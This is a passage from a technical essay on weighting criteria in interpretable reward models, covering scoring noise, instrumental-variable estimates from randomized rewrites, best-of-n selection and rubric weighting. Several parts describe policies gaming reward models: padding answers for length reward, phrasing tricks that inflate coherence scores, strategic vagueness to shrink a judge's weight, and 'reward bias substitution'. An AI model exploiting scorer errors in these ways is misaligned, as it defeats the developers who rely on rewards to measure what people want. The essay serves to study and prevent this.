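| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

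Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The new pairs always penalize the added property, but people liked structure as much as the models did, so the models' preference for it didn't need correcting.

For length, noise in the human votes may be what limits the model's agreement with the majority. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree on one in four, although the judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. With votes this noisy, even a model that matched people's average preference perfectly would often disagree with the majority on a particular pair. The average over all the pairs is more trustworthy, because random errors in the votes pull it towards 50% and it was still well below that.

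### A random rewrite as an instrument

These experiments show whether people react to a change but not how much they value one point of coherence on a rating scale. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report how many points each property moved, so their percentages can't be converted into weights. A researcher who also scores the rewrites can convert them by using the random assignment as an instrument.

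Suppose each response A has a clear version and a muddled one, and a coin toss decides which version annotators compare with its rival B. Let $Z$ be 1 for the clear version and 0 for the muddled one, $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $x$ be the true coherence of the version shown. If the rewrite affects the choice only through coherence, the weight is

$$\beta = \frac{E[y \mid Z=1] - E[y \mid Z=0]}{E[x \mid Z=1] - E[x \mid Z=0]},$$

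the change in preference divided by the change in the true property. If the clear versions win 60% of the time and the muddled ones 50%, and their true coherence differs by 0.8 points, the weight is 10/0.8 = 12.5 percentage points per point of coherence.

Nobody observes $x$, so the researcher uses the score $s = x + u$ instead. The denominator becomes

$$\big(E[x \mid Z=1] - E[x \mid Z=0]\big) + \big(E[u \mid Z=1] - E[u \mid Z=0]\big).$$

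The second bracket is zero if the scorer's errors have the same average for both versions. Random noise then averages out, because the ratio uses the average scores of the two versions and not the variance of the scores. At a reliability of 0.3, an ordinary regression would shrink the weight from 12.5 points to less than 4, while the ratio would still give 12.5. With 1,000 responses in each group and a true standard deviation of 1, the noise raises the ratio's standard error only from about 2.7 to 2.9 points.

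Choosing the version by coin toss also ensures that it is unrelated to whatever else annotators like about the response, whereas a second judge's score may be related to those other qualities.

Systematic errors in the scores still matter. A scorer that registers only half of the change halves the denominator and so doubles the estimated weight. A model trained to predict human ratings can understate changes in this way when its predictions are uncertain. With yes-or-no criteria, even random mistakes shrink the measured change. Suppose a rewrite adds a refusal to every response, but the scorer mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of non-refusals. The measured share of refusals then rises from 10% to 90% instead of from 0% to 100%, which makes the estimated effect of a refusal 25% too large.

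Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar ratio for what readers perceive. Their example is a candidate's military background in a political biography. If mentioning it raises a candidate's rating by 6 points, and 75% of readers notice it, the effect among those who notice is 8 points. This assumes that the mention never makes a reader less likely to perceive a military background, and that it has no effect on readers who don't notice it. Imai and Nakamura doubt that the second assumption always holds, since a text can influence people without their noticing. They also suggest asking about the perception after the rating, because the question could draw attention to the feature.

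### When the rewrite changes something else

The ratio attributes the whole change in preference to coherence. If the rewrite also changes completeness by $\Delta_m$, and completeness has a weight of $\gamma$, the estimate becomes

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\Delta_m}{\Delta_x},$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the change in coherence. Suppose the clear versions are also 0.2 points more complete, and a point of completeness is worth 25 percentage points. The estimated weight of coherence rises from 12.5 to 18.75. If the rewrite had changed coherence by only 0.2 points, the estimate would be 37.5, three times the correct value. A timid rewrite is therefore risky even in a huge sample, because dividing by a small change magnifies every side effect.

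Showing people two rewrites, as RATE does, removes the side effects that occur whichever way the criterion is changed. To account for a side effect that occurs in only one direction, a researcher can score the other property that changes and randomise a second rewrite aimed at it. The two experiments give two equations for the weights on the criterion and the property. This requires the researcher to have thought of the property, and its score, like the criterion's, must be right on average.

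Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also argue that random assignment is not enough, because altering one property of a text is rarely "surgical" and usually changes others. They propose adjusting for the rest of the text through its embedding. However, a good embedding also encodes which version a reader saw, leaving no comparable texts in the other group, so they first remove information about the altered property from the embedding. In simulations, this gave more accurate effect estimates than adjusting for the full embedding.

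Researchers can also vary the wording. Imai and Nakamura describe an experiment by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. Fong and Grimmer wrote about 15 variants of each feature, such as the protesters' bravery, and combined two or three variants at random. An odd phrase in one variant then has little influence on the result, but a side effect shared by all the variants remains.

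### Properties that cannot change alone

All of these methods assume that the property can change while the others stay the same. Imai and Nakamura give an example in which it can't. Changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" also requires changing "her" to "his", so no experiment on such sentences can separate the effect of the title from that of the pronoun. Adjusting for the other features may not help in such cases. In their simulations with weak confounding, their estimator had a bias of −0.33 when the feature could change alone, compared with 3.61 for a simple difference in averages. When it could not change alone, their estimator had a bias of 3.23, compared with 2.20 for the simple difference.

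Correctness is often hard to change without changing other criteria. Replacing the final number in a mathematical solution makes the answer wrong, but it also makes the solution less coherent, because the answer no longer matches the working. Changing the working to match may alter the length and difficulty of the explanation. Facts are easier to change on their own. An answer can give the wrong year for a battle with no other change, but this tests only one kind of error, and only on readers who know the date or look it up.

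Some properties don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A low reward for that sentence would be little evidence of how the reward model treats negative sentiment in ordinary writing.

Rewrites can also be more extreme than anything in the preference data. Annotators who mark down only badly muddled answers would react strongly to shuffled sentences, and the resulting weight would overstate how much coherence matters among ordinary responses. Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it where it is present. People may also pay more attention to a property when it is the main difference between two texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this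 as one reason structure was more closely related to people's choices in their experiment than in the training data.

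## Whether a training reward should use corrected weights

A correction or an experiment may show that coherence matters more to people than its fitted weight implies. Whether a developer should then put the larger weight into the reward depends on how the reward will be used. The fitted weight is usually better for predicting preferences from noisy scores, even though it describes the annotators less accurately.

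### Prediction against explanation

Suppose true coherence has a variance of 1, each point of it adds a point to the annotator's rating, and everything else that affects the rating also has a variance of 1. The coherence score has a reliability of 0.5, so its error has a variance of 1 too. If a head multiplies the score $s$ by a weight $b$ to predict the rating $y$, its average squared error is

$$E[(y - bs)^2] = (1-b)^2 + b^2 + 1.$$

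The first term comes from true coherence that the head's output misses, and the second from scoring error that the weight carries into the output. The third is everything that coherence doesn't explain.

The fitted weight of 0.5 gives the smallest possible error, 1.5. The underlying weight of 1 and a weight of 0 both give an error of 2. A head that uses the annotators' underlying weight therefore predicts their ratings no better than a head that ignores coherence, and it would predict them worse if the reliability were below 0.5.

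*MEBoost* (2017), a paper on choosing among variables measured with error, cites John Buonaccorsi's argument that correcting the weights only makes predictions less accurate if future predictions will use the same noisy scores. In one exception in the paper's simulations, correction reduced the prediction error even with noisy scores. The correction there also affected which variables entered the model, so Buonaccorsi's argument is safest when the criteria are already fixed and the sample is large.

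The future scores also have to be as noisy as the old ones. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied medical models whose inputs are measured differently in research and in practice. For example, a study might average several blood pressure readings while a clinic takes one. In their simulations, such differences could make the predicted probabilities too inaccurate to be clinically useful.

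Replacing the judge has the same effect on a reward model. In the example above, a better judge with an error variance of 0.25 would raise the best weight from 0.5 to 0.8, but the underlying weight would stay at 1. More uniform responses would lower the best weight because they make the scores less reliable.

### Choosing the best of several responses

The choice of weights affects which response wins only when there are two or more criteria. With a single criterion, any positive weight puts the responses in the same order.

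Plant breeders have a well-developed theory for this problem because they select plants using noisy measurements of several traits. *Genomic Selection for Optimum Index with Dry Biomass Yield*, a study of sorghum, distinguishes two sets of weights. The "economic" weight of a trait is the profit from improving it by one unit. Breeders rank plants with the index weights, which are chosen so that the total score correlates best with a plant's true merit. The formula for the index weights is the one given earlier for fitted weights with several criteria, with the economic weights in place of the underlying ones.

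According to *Identification of Spring Wheat with Superior Agronomic Performance under Contrasting Nitrogen Managements*, the expected gain in true merit from selection is

$$R = k\,\sigma_H\,\rho,$$

where $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of true merit, $\rho$ is the correlation between the index and true merit, and $k$ measures how strict the selection is. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. If everything is normally distributed, $k$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for 16 responses.

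Suppose people value a point of correctness and a point of coherence equally, with an underlying weight of 1 for each. The true qualities are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The correctness score has a reliability of 0.9 and the coherence score 0.3. The table shows how far the best of 16 responses is above average, in true quality and in reward:

| Weights (correctness, coherence) | True correctness | True coherence | True total | Reward |
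|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 3.72 |
| Fitted (0.9, 0.3) | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Correctness only (0.9, 0) | 1.68 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Underlying, with six coherence scores averaged (1, 1) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.79 |
| Fitted, with six coherence scores averaged (0.9, 0.72) | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Selecting the response with the highest reward favours responses whose scoring errors raise their reward. With the underlying weights, errors account for more than half of the selected response's lead in reward, and nearly all of that error is in the coherence score. The error does enough harm here that dropping coherence works just as well as giving it its full weight. The fitted weights discount each score by the right amount, so the selected response is on average as good as its reward implies.

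Training with the fitted weights also favours whatever the scorer measures well. It improves correctness three times as much as coherence, although people value the two equally. A developer who can't make the coherence score more accurate should still use the fitted weights, because the true total is 15% higher than with the underlying weights.

Measuring coherence better helps more than choosing between fitted and underlying weights. If a developer averages six coherence scores with independent errors, their reliability rises to 0.72. The fitted weights then improve coherence twice as much as before and raise the true total by another 16%. The choice of weights no longer matters much, since the total is 2.25 with fitted weights and 2.23 with underlying weights.

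### What changes during training

Reinforcement learning updates the policy (the language model being trained) using many scored responses, so random errors in the scores can average out. Suppose a new writing style raises true coherence by 1 point and lowers correctness by 0.5, and people prefer it by 0.5 points. Because the errors in the scores average zero, the style's average reward also rises by 0.5 under the underlying weights. Under the fitted weights, its average reward changes by 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so training discourages a style that people prefer.

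This argument for corrected weights has merit, but it doesn't apply to best-of-n, where each choice depends on a few noisy scores. The argument is stronger with more data. Noise makes every update less precise, so a short training run with few responses has some of the same problem as best-of-n.

Corrected weights are also larger overall. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. Doubling all the weights therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point, even though the ratios between the weights haven't changed. To compare fitted and corrected weights fairly, the developer has to rescale the reward or adjust the penalty.

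Training can also separate qualities that usually go together. In the earlier example, where correctness was scored with noise and length was measured exactly, annotators cared only about correctness, but the fitted weights were 0.39 on correctness and 0.37 on length. The weight on length helps when choosing among ordinary responses, because longer ones are more often correct. Without it, the true correctness of the response chosen from 16 falls from 1.38 to 1.25 standard deviations above average. But a policy can learn to add words without making its answers more correct, and this weight would reward it for doing so.

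Errors that a policy can exploit in this way are not random noise, and they can spoil best-of-n selection too. Under the normal model, generating more responses always helps, because $k$ keeps growing. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an ordinary reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem, a drop that independent normal errors couldn't cause.

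One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which extreme overratings are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites an analysis by Kwa and colleagues of how such errors can make optimisation fail catastrophically. A few badly overrated responses can be enough to cause failure. In an exact calculation with a handful of possible outputs, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gave rare, poor outputs too high a reward. As $n$ increased, selection first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. The true reward then fell towards 0.10 because the same overrated output was chosen nearly every time.

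A small weight only partly protects against tricks that inflate a score. A phrasing trick that adds 3 points to the coherence score earns 3 points of reward at a weight of 1 and 0.9 at a weight of 0.3, so the policy still gains by learning it.

Yu and colleagues instead lowered the rewards of unusual responses. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses, and subtracted a penalty based on its prediction error. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. The penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the second network had not been trained on, where accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it. Lowering a criterion's weight can't target unusual responses in this way, because it shrinks good and suspicious scores by the same factor.

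### Importance weights and reliability weights

Some of the best evidence on this choice comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a prompt that a language model uses to judge responses. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, from November 2026, defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, so a criterion with a weight of 3 and a gain of 5 has less influence than one with a weight of 1 and a gain of 20.

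The obvious remedy is to divide each criterion's scores by its gain, as one might divide a weight by a reliability. The researchers did this using the true labels and measured how often the total rewards put a whole group of responses in the correct order. With the judge's continuous scores, accuracy fell in every setting, by up to 15.04 percentage points. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the error in that criterion's scores, which is the same trade-off as in the calculations above. The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers estimated the gains separately for each group of responses, and a gain estimated from six responses can be close to zero by chance.

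They also compared three sets of weights on PointRubric, a benchmark with known correct verdicts. Its official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. The correct ranking was calculated with these weights, so they are the right importance weights by definition. Yet compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The losses were small, between two and five groups out of about 520, so the safest conclusion is that correct importance weights do not guarantee better rankings when the scores are imperfect.

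A small network learned weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. These weights raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.2 points in nine of the ten settings and lowered it by 0.19 points in the tenth. Like weights fitted to preferences, they can reflect both how much a criterion matters and how well the judge scores it. They also require labelled data and, according to the paper, overfit easily.

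Using a better judge raised accuracy more than changing how the weaker judge's scores were combined. With equal weights, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy from 75.30% to 84.89% on PointRubric's training set, and from 14.87% to 36.99% on a harder set of rubrics. The best way of combining Mistral-7B's scores reached only 77.46% and 16.11%. These results suggest that improving the measurement should come before adjusting the weights, at least when a much better judge is available.

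Two papers from October 2026 each address half of the weighting problem. In the first, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight each judgment by its reliability alone. Their method works like this:

1. The judge answers the same yes-or-no question about a criterion in six different wordings.
2. The majority answer becomes the verdict.
3. The researchers compare the level of agreement with about 2,000 earlier judgments for which they know the correct answer.
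4. The weight is roughly the share of those earlier judgments that were at least as far from the correct answer as this one is from a unanimous verdict.

The method gives full weight to a unanimous verdict and little to an even split. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate uncertainty with labelled examples. Across five benchmarks and three judges, it chose the preferred response 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often than equal weights did. When Pan and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate on a chat benchmark was 76.5%, compared with 61.9% for equal weights.

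A mistake that the judge makes under all six wordings still gets full weight. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that training may produce responses unlike the ones they used for calibration. Another risk is that the weights depend on the response, so a policy could learn to be vague where it fails a criterion. For example, a response that clearly meets one criterion and clearly fails another scores 0.5. If vague phrasing makes the judge unsure about the failed criterion and lowers its weight to 0.2, the score rises to 1/1.2, or 0.83.

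*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria by importance alone, without using information about how well the judge can score them. A language model reads the prompt and the rubric, then picks the more important criterion in every pair, seeing each pair in both orders. If too many of its answers contradict each other, it compares the pairs again. The method then calculates the weights that best fit the comparisons.

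On six benchmarks, these weights were 1.3 to 4.2 points more accurate than equal weights, although Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these weights reached a length-adjusted win rate of 23.5%, compared with 19.1% with equal weights. The weights reflect a language model's judgment of what matters, so they are not evidence about what people value.

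| Source of the weights | Reflects importance | Reflects reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on people's preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Official weights in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* | Yes | No |
| Learned weights in the same paper | Yes | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, according to a language model | No |

Combining how much people care about a criterion and how noisily it is scored into one weight can give a better reward, but it hides why a weight is small. A better scorer would make the criterion much more useful if noise shrank the weight, but would hardly help if people care little about the criterion. HelpSteer2's reward weights, which its developers tuned for accuracy on a benchmark, are just as hard to interpret.

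Merged weights also go out of date when the judge changes, and replacing them takes new preference data. If a developer keeps the underlying weights and the error estimates separately, as breeders do with their economic weights and measurements, they can calculate new training weights by updating only the error estimates. Separate records also help someone who wants to change a weight, as Gaebler and colleagues did for sycophancy, because they show whether the old weight was small because of a weak preference or measurement error.

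### Correcting one criterion alone

In the example with a noisy correctness score, a full correction raises the weight on correctness and removes the weight on length. A developer worried about long answers might only remove the weight on length. The reward then no longer favours length, but it still undervalues correctness relative to every other quality the model rewards.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a one-sided change of this kind in May 2026, with an ordinary reward model instead of an interpretable head. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward, with four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell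 from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy stops exploiting one feature and starts exploiting a correlated one. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

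They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out this kind of failure. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses. Only the starting language model differs. Every score on the test responses is identical in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. After training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias to a different feature in the third, and makes the responses worse without shifting the bias in the fourth. None of 30 published methods for reducing reward model biases came with enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

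A higher score on a benchmark like RewardBench is therefore not enough to justify a corrected weight. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the changed reward in best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting models. They also recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness in the results. To test a corrected weight on coherence, a developer could train one model with the fitted weights and another with the corrected ones, keep both equally close to the starting model, and ask people which model's answers they prefer.
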